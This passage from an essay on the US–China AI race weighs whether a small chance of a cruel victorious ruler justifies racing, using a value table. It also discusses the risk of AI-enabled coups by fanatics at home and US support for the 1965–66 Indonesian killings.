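The case for a limit is that nobody knows these numbers. The survey method stops at −1, and the conclusion in the example depends on whether the right figure is −10 or −100. Without a limit, someone could justify almost any policy by imagining a sufficiently horrible outcome and giving it a tiny probability. People's behaviour also suggests that −100 is too low for a normal lifespan. Thousands of people joined the French Resistance knowing that the Gestapo tortured prisoners, and many must have put their risk of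 torture well above 1%. But they took that risk partly for others, so their choices don't show exactly how bad they thought torture would be for themselves.

A value of −100 also implies something few people would accept. If each side's victory carried a 1% chance of such an outcome, both winning and losing would be worth less than 0, and the best choice would be to make humanity extinct before anyone won. Some people who think preventing suffering matters far more than anything else might accept that, but someone who wants their country to race in order to save it can't.

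### When the cruel ruler is on one's own side

A terrible outcome is a reason to race only if racing makes it less likely. Racing reduces the chance that a foreign sadist wins, but it could also bring a sadist to power at home. The table shows the results for the earlier example, with catastrophe risks of 15% and 5%. It assumes that the terrible outcome is worth −10 and that a victory without it is worth 1 to the winning country and 0.8 to the losing one.

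| Chance of the terrible outcome | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.80 | Restraint |
| 1% if the rival wins | 0.75 | 0.72 | Racing |
| 1% whoever wins | 0.69 | 0.70 | Restraint, narrowly |
| 1% whoever wins, but 2% if one's own side wins by racing | 0.63 | 0.70 | Restraint |

A 1% chance of a cruel foreign ruler is enough to make racing the better choice, but an equal chance of a cruel ruler at home cancels the effect. Americans who want to race could reply that the chances aren't equal, because elections and courts make a sadist less likely to rule the United States than China. Elections and courts do provide that protection today, but they might not survive an American victory.

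*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics and malevolent people are more likely than others to attempt a coup, and more likely to succeed because they are more ruthless. It suggests that the danger of an AI-enabled coup may be especially high in the United States, where a few companies have the most advanced AI. A long and bitter race could also make each population hate the other, which would make it easier for a victorious leader to claim that the losers deserved to suffer.

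Fear of a rival has led a democracy to support atrocities before. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people whom they accused of being communists. The United States encouraged them and supplied intelligence. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author accepts that the United States bears substantial responsibility, and attributes its role to fanatical anti-communists' belief that any means of stopping the enemy was justified. American voters didn't ask for the killings, and most knew little about them.

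If careful countries hold back on AI and can't stop the others, the winner is more likely to care little about safety or other people. That is a strong reason to want an agreement that inspectors can check, but a weaker reason to race, because a country can't know in advance who will control its AI when the race is over.
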